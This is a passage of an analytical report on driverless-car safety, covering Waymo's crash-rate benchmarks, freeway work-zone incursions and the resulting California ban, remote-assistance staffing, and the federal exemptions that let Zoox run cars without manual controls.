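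The newest peer-reviewed study, *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), deals with time as well as place. It combined crash records with hourly traffic data for the four counties where Waymo had driven most. From midnight to 4 a.m., people's crash rates per mile were 2.0 to 4.8 times the average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times the average at weekends. As a taxi service, Waymo does about four times as large a share of its driving overnight as the average motorist does (Awan, 2026, *Waymo research*).

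Over 127 million miles through September 2025, Scanlon and colleagues found these reductions against people driving in the same places at the same hours:

| Outcome of the crash | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 77% to 88% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 86% | 80% to 93% |
| Serious injury or death | 90% | 78% to 100% |

The matching raised the human benchmark by 41% to 71%, depending on the outcome. Even without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be between 69% and 75%, instead of 82%. But Awan reports that 53% of the injury crashes Waymo avoided would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. More people drive tired or drunk during those hours, so some of Waymo's advantage is over impaired drivers. Its advantage over sober, attentive drivers is presumably smaller.

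California's data are newer. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo reported 201 collisions there in 33.3 million miles, or 6.0 per million, according to Hubbard. The quarter before, it reported 291 in about 28 million miles, or roughly 10.3 per million. The state counts any contact, so these figures can't be compared with the human rate, but they can show whether one company is improving. A fall that large is very unlikely to be chance. Waymo also drove more empty miles in the third quarter, which might involve fewer risky stops at the curb, but collisions per ride also fell by about 29%.

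### Easy streets and chosen benchmarks

Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison with human drivers partly accounts for this. The human figures come from the same counties and exclude freeways, so avoiding rural highways does not give Waymo an advantage. Waymo's cars also drive at difficult hours. In the IIHS sample, 41% of the driverless Waymo crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones.

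But 48% of those Waymo crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of the human ones. Waymo may simply have driven more on slow streets, where crashes do less harm. Weighting by map cells wouldn't fully correct for that, because one cell can contain both a busy avenue and a quiet side street. The cities in the comparison also get almost no snow, so the data include very little winter driving by either Waymo or humans. These limits don't weaken the case for a driverless taxi in Phoenix, but they mean the comparison provides almost no evidence for a car that can go anywhere.

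A more suspicious reader will point out that Waymo's employees chose the benchmark. They had good reasons for each choice, but the choices add up. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure for the wider urban area is 1.27. It is worth seeing what happens when someone chooses differently:

| Comparison of injury crash rates | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
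|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own comparison | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| The same, with no allowance for unreported human crashes | 0.67 | 2.56 | 74% |
| IIHS, minor crashes removed from Waymo's side | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Waymo's full count against the IIHS human rate | 0.67 | 1.49 | 55% |

The comparison in the last row is deliberately unfair to Waymo. It counts every alleged injury in Waymo's crashes but assumes that human drivers report all of theirs. The two sets of data also cover different years. Waymo's rate is still much lower. The exact percentage depends on the benchmark, but the difference remains with any reasonable choice.

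Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on police reports or on anyone's reading of a crash description. Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes their result as 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against people driving recent cars with modern safety features, so having newer cars doesn't fully explain Waymo's advantage.

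These crash rates are not completely independent of Waymo. Two of the three IIHS researchers had written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff, and all of the rates use mileage that Waymo supplied. The company would run a large legal risk by hiding an injury crash from NHTSA, but no national rule requires it to report its mileage or have it audited.

### Empty cars, freeways and new software

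In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos had no one aboard to be hurt, so some of the reduction in injuries has nothing to do with better driving. A driverless car's crash is less likely to injure someone than a human driver's crash, and Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of that difference. But empty cars can't account for most of the gap in crash rates. Airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%. In the IIHS data, even crashes that injured nobody were 63% less frequent than among human drivers.

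Crash rates per mile do not account for the extra driving that robotaxis do without passengers. Hubbard's figures imply that Waymo drives about 8.2 miles in California for each ride, with the passenger aboard for 4.25 of them. Taking a Waymo instead of driving one's own car therefore nearly doubles the miles driven. The 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile becomes about 66% per trip. That is still a large benefit, but it would vanish for trips that people would otherwise have made by train, or not at all. Teoh and colleagues point out more generally that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or even reverse the gain.

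The lack of freeway data is harder to answer. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. It halted freeway service for more than two months until the end of July 2026, according to Hubbard, and suspended it again in November. Around 22% of human drivers' crash involvements in the IIHS study areas were on interstates and freeways. Freeways are also a tougher test because people drive more safely on them. Across the 50 largest US urban areas, Awan reports, people's rate of fatal crashes was 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways. A system could crash much less often than people on surface streets and still crash more often than they do on freeways. Large-scale driverless service has to include freeways, and nobody has published a freeway crash rate that would show whether it can.

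Waymo's totals also combine old and new software versions, so they could still look good after a bad update. In its previous release, Waymo reported about 156 injury crashes in 220.6 million miles through March 2026. Subtracting these from the June totals leaves about 27 crashes in the 50.7 million miles from April to June, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 through March. The difference could be due to chance, and later corrections to old cases make it slightly less precise, but the newer software shows no sign of being worse.

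The same subtraction gives zero new crashes with a serious injury or death in those three months, when human drivers would have had about 11. The zero is less certain because some recent serious crashes may be missing. Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown until it obtains the police report.

### Deaths

At least two people died in 2025 in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In San Francisco in January, a speeding driver ran into vehicles waiting at a red light, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. Police arrested the driver. In Tempe, Arizona, in September, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian. Another vehicle then hit the motorcyclist, and its driver fled. Police did not blame the Waymo in either case. This count excludes Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe because a safety driver was at the wheel.

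Fatal crashes are rare among human drivers too, so two deaths in that many miles do not prove that Waymo's cars are safe. In the IIHS study areas, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If the two crashes of 2025 are the only ones, Waymo's count is a third of the expected number. But a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have two or fewer over that distance about 6% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

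Adjusting for the late hours and dense streets in which Waymo drives would make its record compare better. If fatal crashes follow the same pattern as other crashes, the adjustment would raise the expected number from six to between eight and ten, and a count of two would be good evidence of a lower rate. Nobody has yet made this adjustment properly for deaths.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with no deaths must drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no worse than the national average. Waymo has driven about that far, but its fleet has had deaths, so that threshold no longer applies. By the same method, a fleet with two deaths needs about 580 million miles. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would reach that total around the end of 2027 if there are no more deaths. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to make a separate claim about deaths.

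Some indirect evidence comes from simulations in which Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software in place of one driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, Waymo was testing its own product, and simulating known kinds of crash can't reveal new kinds of fatal mistake. The reduction in serious injuries is better evidence, because it comes from real traffic and fatal crashes usually resemble those that cause serious injuries. A car that causes so few serious injuries is unlikely to kill more people than human drivers do, though a rare and lethal software fault could still produce that result.

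### Cars without a wheel, and cars without lidar

Almost all of these miles come from cars that still have a steering wheel, but nobody was behind it to prevent a crash. Waymo's results are therefore good evidence that a car can do without manual controls on city streets. That evidence doesn't extend to other companies' cars, such as the Zoox and the Cybercab, which have different software, sensors and bodies.

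There is little data on the other operators. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless service in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS sample that were or may have been worth reporting. Teoh and colleagues thought Cruise's car was or may have been the main contributor in 22% of them, compared with 16% for Waymo. These are shares of each company's crashes, so they don't show which company crashed more often per mile.

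Zoox had ten such crashes between 2021 and 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). None appears in the data as driverless, and all happened before Zoox opened to the public, so they have almost no bearing on its present service. As of July 2026, only Waymo published the driverless mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, so IIHS could not calculate one for any other company, including Zoox.

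Tesla's early record is poor but hard to interpret. The company began its taxi service in Austin in June 2025, using Model Y cars with an employee aboard as a safety monitor, and had reported 14 crashes by mid-January 2026. Electrek used a chart in Tesla's financial results to estimate that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles, which gives 17 or 18 crashes per million miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 10 to 29. Waymo's 6.0 per million in California isn't a fair comparison, because the state and federal rules count different incidents. Tesla also withheld the descriptions of its crashes as confidential, so outsiders couldn't tell how many were its fault. The figures don't measure driverless performance either, because the monitor could intervene.

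The evidence that could settle a long-running dispute about sensors is therefore missing. Waymo and Zoox combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Tesla uses only cameras. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argues that people drive by sight, and that a car with several kinds of sensor needs a way to resolve conflicting readings. Cameras are also cheap, which would matter a good deal for a large-scale service.

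The usual reply is that human driving is a low standard, especially at night, and that a camera has to infer distances that lidar measures directly. Glare, fog and dust can also blind a camera when radar still works. NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's supervised system concerns these conditions and gives this worry some support. But the inquiry covers cars with drivers, and a crash in fog doesn't show whether the cameras failed to capture the hazard or the software failed to recognize it.

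Nobody outside Waymo can tell how much of its low crash rate comes from each of its detailed maps, cautious software and remote staff. Tesla's published crash rates for supervised driving are similarly hard to interpret, because they reflect the combined performance of the cameras, the software and an owner who corrects their mistakes.

A direct test would not take long. In Austin, Waymo has 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.25. A camera-only fleet that drove about 0.9 million miles there without an injury crash would show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. To show that it was no worse than Waymo, it would need to drive about 5.8 million miles without one. If Tesla's 1,000 or so Cybercabs each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 0.9 million miles in nine days and 5.8 million in two months. Injury crashes would lengthen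 the test, but not by years. For outsiders to judge the result, Tesla would have to publish its driverless mileage and stop withholding the details of its crashes.

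## When driverless cars fail: case reports, remote help and retrieval

Crash rates leave out much of what goes wrong with driverless cars. They don't count a car that drives through a closed work zone without hitting anyone, or one that stops in front of an ambulance. Individual cases show which situations the software can't handle and who has to deal with the result. Waymo also lost its freeway service because of such cases in November 2026, when its crash record was better than ever.

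### A year on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). It later offered them in five of its 13 operating areas. Aguilar Prieto lists the five: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

The problems began in Phoenix in April. The first three rows below come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the last row comes from Popa.

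| Date in 2026 | Place | Incursions | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks |
| April 19 | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes under construction |
| November 5 | US 101 near Burlingame, California | 3 | Drove into a construction closure |

After the April incursions, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. A month later, seven cars drove between traffic cones in the Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It told NHTSA that the software had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognize the work zone, or both. On June 8, Waymo decided to recall all 3,871 of its cars capable of driverless freeway travel.

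The recall was a software update that Waymo installed on its cars between June 16 and June 29. The new version recognized work zones better, ranked them above other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures in advance, and let remote staff do more for a car that had entered a closure. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on June 25, but public freeway rides didn't return until late July.

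The fix lasted a little over three months in public service before three cars entered the closure on US 101 on November 5. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective November 11. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard", according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026), published when the order became public six days later. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, although it still tests there with specialists at the wheel. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably handle work zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway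 hazards. The DMV has given no timeline.

Driverless service has kept spreading on city streets. Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week there, according to Popa. Uber and the developer Motional removed the safety drivers from their Las Vegas robotaxis in early December, according to *Self-driving & robotaxis* on the news site AIAIAI.FYI.

### Why the fix may have failed

Waymo said the US 101 incursions caused no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated incidents". It also cites its low crash rates, but those exclude freeways and so aren't relevant to the DMV's complaint.

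All 16 incursions in the table happened on just four days, probably because the cars share their software. A confusing closure might mislead a few human drivers in a hundred, but it can mislead every Waymo that arrives. Shared software also lets a company that notices the first mistake immediately send the rest of the fleet another way. Unless the seven cars in May arrived almost together, nobody at Waymo did this in time.

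Freeway roadworks are common, but each site has its own arrangement of signs, cones and machinery, so the incursions fit Koopman's long-tail argument fairly well. A car that has learned to obey a ramp-closure sign may still misread a gap between cones. A more hopeful explanation is that Waymo's cars have a single weakness, which better training and closure data from road agencies could mostly fix.

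The dates don't show which explanation is right. Waymo's freeway service ran for five months before the first incursion in the table. After the service returned, the next one came in a little over three months. The number of incursions per mile may still have fallen, because the fleet was larger by the autumn, but Waymo doesn't publish the freeway mileage needed to check.

It is clearer that Waymo misjudged its own readiness. It found a cause, fixed it, and considered the updated software good enough to carry the public. Presumably that software passed tests based on the incidents in April and May, which would have shown only that it could handle those situations. Waymo's mistake makes a company's confidence weaker evidence of what its car can do, including the confidence a maker shows by leaving out the steering wheel.

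Other Waymo recalls also concern situations that most drivers would recognize. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars could stop for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. It reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the service spreads, its cars keep meeting situations for which they have no set response.

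Waymo seems to lose riders when its freeway service is suspended. In July and August, when most or all freeway rides were suspended, it averaged about 288,000 rides a week in California, 9% fewer than in June, according to Hubbard. The figure rose by about 24% in September as freeway access returned. Summer demand may explain part of the change. The ban matters mainly for driverless service at large scale. Even if the suspension lasts months, four years remain until the end of 2030, but a third failed fix would be much stronger evidence for the decade-scale view.

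### Cruise, the power cut and the smoke

The worst injury in such a case happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but ran over her, then stopped. It then pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Engineers hired by Cruise later found that the car had pulled over because its software misclassified the collision as a side impact.

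Pulling over is normally the right response to a minor collision, but it did harm here because the software misjudged what had just happened. A human driver would probably have either known that someone was under the car or got out to look. The incident was over within seconds, so a remote assistant had little chance to prevent the harm.

Cruise also did not give regulators a full account of the dragging at first. California suspended its driverless permits later that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A badly handled crash can therefore end a driverless service, even one that operates only in a limited area.

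During the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025, Waymo cars blocked streets while waiting for help from remote staff. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to go. The cars mostly drove as designed, but they all depended on the same group of staff, and with lights out across much of the city, requests arrived faster than staff could answer.

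In the third case, on June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene that crews had not yet coned off. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* quotes the company's report that the car "braked hard while attempting to steer away" and then stopped. It reversed out with help from remote staff, and the firefighters could then place their cones. Nobody was hurt.

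Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its robotaxis because it might not detect heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). In the only such event the company found, a car detected the danger late and stopped where firefighters needed to work. The event shows that stopping is not always an adequate response to an unfamiliar situation. Because 105 cars cover few miles, finding only one event doesn't show that the problem is rare.

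### From the car's question to the human's answer

Remote staff had a part in both the power cut and the smoke case. Their work usually begins with a question from the car. Waymo (2024) gives the example of a construction site where an unusual arrangement of cones could mean that a lane is shifting or closed. A request goes roughly like this:

1. The ADS sends a question, such as which lane the cones close, and keeps control of the car while it waits.
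2. Waymo's system assigns the question to a free agent with training in that type of request.
3. The agent looks at live video from the car's cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The agent can also rewind the video.
4. The agent answers the question or suggests a path.
5. The ADS checks the answer against what its sensors now detect, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
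6. The agent goes back to the pool and takes the next request, usually from another car.

US Senator Edward Markey's inquiry to seven companies in February 2026 produced more detail. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from the driverless-truck company Aurora, and Markey's office published it with other companies' replies. Waymo told Markey that answering a car's request for help takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car usually solves its problem before the answer arrives. The simplest requests are to check whether a car is clean or empty. A senior Waymo team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing.

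The ADS can reject some bad advice from remote agents. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Wrong answers about what something means are much harder to catch. Cameras and lidar can show whether a path is clear, but the car requests help with a question like whether a bus is loading children because its software can't tell reliably, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that the NTSB found a remote agent's wrong information had led a Waymo to pass a school bus illegally.

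### Remote driving and the limits of delay

Most US companies say they don't allow remote driving, though Tesla does as a last resort. The table gives the companies' statements from the letters and from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote center, excluding the time a person needs to think.

| Company | Remote driving | Reported delay |
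|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Nuro | No | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Up to 10 mph, after other methods fail | Not given |
| Waymo | No, apart from an emergency tool it had never used | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | No | 333 milliseconds at worst |

Waymo's emergency tool can move a stopped car from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, staff had used it only in training. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide do use remote driving, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

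It can be hard to tell from outside whether a remote employee is assisting a car or driving it. Quartz (2026) reported that a Zoox employee "took remote control" of the car in the smoke, whereas Zoox said the employee gave it guidance. If the employee suggested a path backwards and the ADS did the steering and braking, it was assistance.

Delay matters far more for driving, because a remote driver sees the road late and the command then takes time to travel back. With a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, 0.3 seconds pass between an event and the command reaching the car, even if the driver reacts instantly. The car travels 1.3 metres in that time at 10 mph, 3.4 metres at 25 mph and 8.7 metres at 65 mph. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Given these distances, Tesla's 10 mph limit is sensible, as is its rule that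 staff may take direct control only when the car is stationary.

A transmission delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters for remote assistance, because the agent needs several seconds to look and answer. But a car on a freeway at 65 mph covers about 290 metres in 10 seconds, so an agent cannot help a car in time if it is already entering a work zone at speed. Waymo says remote assistance isn't designed to prevent collisions in real time. The instruction to slow down at a suspected hazard, which Waymo added in the June recall, makes a collision less likely and gives the agent time to answer.

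The companies also have to plan for a lost connection. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Zoox and Nuro also describe automatic safe stops. Aurora's trucks are designed to pull off the freeway if nobody answers. Senator Edward J. Markey's office objects that a car designed to stop when it loses contact depends on its remote staff. The car does depend on them to finish its trip, but to avoid a crash it only needs to be able to stop safely by itself. A citywide network failure would severely test that ability, because hundreds of cars would need somewhere to stop at the same time.

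### Seventy-three requests an hour

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene. But according to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 assisted stops in the third quarter of 2026, an average of about 4 per 100 rides, or one every 206 miles.

The quarter had 92 days, or 2,208 hours, so Waymo's staff dealt with about 73 stops an hour in California. The number of people busy at any moment is:

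people busy = stops per hour × minutes per stop / 60

Waymo doesn't publish how many minutes each stop takes to handle or how the number of stops varies by hour. The table therefore shows results for three assumed handling times, with the busiest hours assumed to bring three times the average, or 220 stops an hour. The last column shows how many people would have to be on duty to answer at least 95% of requests immediately during those hours, based on the standard formula for staffing call centers.

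| Time per stop | Busy in an average hour | Busy at three times the average | On duty for the busy hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 2 minutes | 2.4 | 7.3 | 13 |
| 5 minutes | 6.1 | 18.3 | 27 |

These are small numbers. Waymo (2026) reported having about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February for 3,000 cars. That is more than the table suggests it needed for California, but the agents also covered other states and handled requests that did not involve a stop.

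The workload would stay manageable in a much larger service. At the 8.2 miles Waymo now drives per ride in California, ten million rides a week would mean 82 million miles. If cars still needed help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, staff would handle about 2,400 stops an hour. At two minutes each, that would keep about 80 people busy on average. Even several hundred people on duty would cost little compared with the drivers they replaced, so the need for routine help is a weak argument against large-scale driverless service.

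The harder problem is handling many requests at once. The call-center formula assumes that requests are independent, as they are when one car is blocked by a parked truck and another by a fallen branch. A power cut breaks that assumption because many requests then have the same cause. If 500 cars reached dead traffic lights within a few minutes and each request took two minutes to answer, answering them all would take 1,000 minutes of work, or 77 minutes for 13 people. All 70 of Waymo's agents would still need 14 minutes, and the waiting cars would block junctions in the meantime.

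The queue gets worse if cars request help repeatedly, since a car that gets through one junction may reach another dead traffic light two streets later. At two minutes per request, 70 people can answer 2,100 requests an hour. If 1,000 cars each request help every ten minutes, 6,000 requests arrive an hour, and the queue grows until the cars stop sending them or the power returns.

Hiring enough people for such an hour would leave nearly all of them idle the rest of the year. A better solution is to reduce the number of questions by having one person confirm that the traffic lights are out across a district, then sending that answer to every car. After the power cut, Waymo said it was giving its cars this kind of information about outages. This should work for the next power cut, but an earthquake or a wildfire evacuation would raise different questions, and the phone network might be down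 as well.

### Moving a car that is stuck

Sometimes advice isn't enough, and someone has to move the car. The steering wheel makes the most difference here:

| What has failed | Car with manual controls | Car without manual controls |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS works but doesn't know what to do | Remote advice, or a person gets in and drives | Remote advice |
| The ADS can't drive, but the motors, brakes and connection work | A person gets in and drives | Slow remote driving, if the maker allows it |
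| The ADS can't drive and the connection is lost | A person gets in and drives | A recovery crew or a tow truck |
| The car has no power or a broken wheel | A tow truck | A tow truck |

The second column assumes that the operator lets a person take over and can unlock the controls. Without that permission, a firefighter in a robotaxi's driver's seat can't drive it any more than they could drive a Zoox.

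Tesla told Markey that remote driving lets it move a car promptly instead of waiting for a first responder or its own field staff. Its staff can also nudge a car forwards or backwards, or restart its systems. These methods matter most for the Cybercab, since nobody can climb in and drive it away. Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders in early December 2026 that Cybercabs get stuck and that staff drive them remotely, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a CNBC report. Musk apparently did not say how often this happens.

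Delays matter most in emergencies. During a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo trying to make a U-turn stopped sideways across the road and blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a nearly two-minute bystander video in which one person pleads with the car to go and another suggests getting into it. People could have shouted instructions to a human driver, though a human might also have panicked.

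Four months later, the top US auto-safety official saw a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders, according to The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). Better driving would prevent some of these cases. A car should recognize smoke, a fire hose or an officer's hand signal before it gets close, even if no cones mark the scene.

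When a car gets in the way, the crew on the street needs to reach someone at the company within seconds who can move it. A crew working beside or underneath a car also needs to know that it won't drive off, as the Cruise crash showed. A steering wheel helps only with a car that is already there. At a large incident, the most useful tool would be a way to close the area to every operator's cars with one message, so that no more arrive.

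### What has become of the human fallback

Waymo describes its remote agents as advisers to a car that drives itself. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that they are human drivers "in a very real sense", though they don't fully operate the car from a distance. Koopman has a point when an agent's answer decides what the car does, as it did beside the school bus. But "driver" suggests someone who can prevent a crash in the next two seconds, which no remote agent can do.

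If all of Waymo's remote staff in California stopped working one morning, the cars would still brake for pedestrians, and crashes would not rise much at first if the cars work as designed. But the service would soon start to break down. Waymo has about 2,000 cars in the state, which averaged roughly 180 miles a day each in the third quarter. At one assisted stop per 206 miles, more than half of them would, within the first day, reach a situation in which they now get help. Some would get moving again on their own, since part of the help is only confirmation. The rest would stay where they were until someone retrieved them.

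Software now does the job of the human who had to take over within seconds. People outside the car still interpret confusing scenes, answer the police and clear the road, and about 70 people could do the remote part of this work for 3,000 cars. This arrangement reduces human labor and is enough for a taxi service in a city with good phone coverage and a recovery crew nearby. The owner of a car without manual controls could perhaps subscribe to remote advice, but on a mountain road would still need a phone signal and would wait a long time for a tow truck.

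## Legal and regulatory records: what a car without controls must satisfy

A car without manual controls is hard to make legal in the US because several federal safety standards require equipment that only a driver would use. Zoox needed four years to get permission to charge for rides in such a car. Tesla declared that its Cybercab already met the standards and put it into service, and the regulator is still investigating that declaration.

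The records of these cases show which cars companies may run, where, and how many. They are mainly relevant to driverless service in a limited area, though the limits on the number of cars and on private sales also matter for the two larger claims. They are poor evidence of how well the cars drive, because no US federal standard covers that.

### A brake rule written for feet

Under a 1966 law, US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), the national rules on equipment and performance. They don't need government approval before selling a new model. NHTSA can then test the cars, demand the maker's evidence, and force a recall if the cars don't comply. States decide who or what may drive on their roads, so California could bar Waymo from its freeways.

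According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), most robotaxis now on US roads comply fully with the federal standards and need no special permission. A Waymo, for example, is an ordinary car with sensors added. It has a brake pedal, and the standards don't require anyone to sit in the driver's seat.

A car with no brake pedal violates FMVSS 135, the brake standard for cars, however quickly it stops. The standard requires that the service brakes, which a driver uses to slow down, as opposed to the parking brake, "shall be activated by means of a foot control." In one of its tests, a car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 metres. A driverless car can do that as well as any other, but the test also limits how hard the tester may press the pedal.

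NHTSA has known about the problem since at least February 2016, when it told Google, whose prototype was designed without pedals, that it was willing to treat the software as the "driver" when interpreting many of the standards. But the brake standard required a foot-operated control, so Google would still have needed an exemption or a new rule. The agency did not propose changing that requirement until June 2026.

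### Zoox's four years

Zoox first tried to do without an exemption. Its car has two rows of seats facing each other and can drive in either direction. In July 2022, the company announced that it had certified the car as meeting all applicable standards. NHTSA (2025) called Zoox an "outlier in the industry" for doing this when an exemption was available. The main steps after that were:

| Date | Step |
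|---|---|
| September 2022 | NHTSA orders Zoox to explain its certification |
| March 2023 | NHTSA opens an investigation, which comes to cover 64 cars |
| December 2024 | NHTSA's inspection report lists several apparent violations |
| June 2025 | Zoox requests an exemption for demonstrations |
| August 4, 2025 | NHTSA grants it and closes the investigation |
| August 22, 2025 | Zoox applies for a commercial exemption |
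| March 2026 | NHTSA asks the public for comments |
| July 31, 2026 | The commercial exemption takes effect |

In its 2025 request, Zoox still defended its certification as based on "a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards, though it recognized that NHTSA thought the standards required hand and foot controls, windshield wipers and mirrors.

The demonstration exemption came from a part of the law that NHTSA had mostly used for imported vehicles. Between 2016 and 2024, it exempted 347 imported self-driving vehicles this way. Besides the limits on roads, weather and fares, NHTSA (2025) allowed Zoox to run no more than 50 cars at once until it had filed a full month's report and met with the agency. Zoox had to notify NHTSA whenever a car was stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes. Each month it had to report every time a car braked or accelerated harder than 0.5 g (about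 4.9 metres per second squared) or lost its connection for more than 15 seconds. It also had to cover or remove any label stating that the car met the federal standards.

Charging fares required a different exemption, usually called Part 555 after the regulation that governs it. An applicant can choose among four legal grounds, and Zoox argued that the standards kept it from selling a car at least as safe overall as a compliant one, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*.

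NHTSA (2026) accepted this and exempted the car from parts of eight standards until July 31, 2028. The standards cover windshield defrosting, windshield wiping, lights, rear visibility, brakes, protection from impacts with the interior, window glass and crash protection. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 cars a year, the most the law allows. According to Sidley, NHTSA had granted only one earlier Part 555 exemption for a self-driving vehicle, which carried no passengers.

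According to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, Zoox's new exemption still requires remote assistants and rules out driving in bad weather. Children under eight may not ride alone, and Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software releases and report monthly on events such as lane departures and traffic citations. NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop if it sees an imminent danger. A Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026) adds that the remote staff must work in the United States, and that Zoox must publish maps of where its cars operate and may not sell the cars to the public.

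NHTSA sets the operating limits in separate letters called Operational Authorizations and can widen those limits as the technology improves, so Zoox doesn't need a new exemption each time it wants to add a neighborhood.

The cap on numbers is only a limited obstacle. Zoox had 105 cars in July 2026, far below 2,500. The two-year maximum of 5,000 cars would provide only about 790,000 rides a week if each were as busy as a Waymo, or 8% of the ten million in the large-scale claim. But that claim doesn't require cars without steering wheels, so a company that wants to grow faster than the cap allows can keep the wheel, as Waymo has.

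### What "equal safety" leaves out

NHTSA granted the Zoox exemption without finding that the vehicle drives as safely as a person. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too*, the agency noted that no performance requirements exist for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver, and that it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption.

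This is because the law requires NHTSA to compare the Zoox with a car that meets all the standards, and those standards don't cover how well anyone drives the car. For the brakes, NHTSA considers whether a Zoox can stop in as short a distance as a car with a pedal, not whether its software will notice a pedestrian at night and decide to brake. States test human drivers on such things before licensing them, but the federal government has no equivalent test for an ADS.

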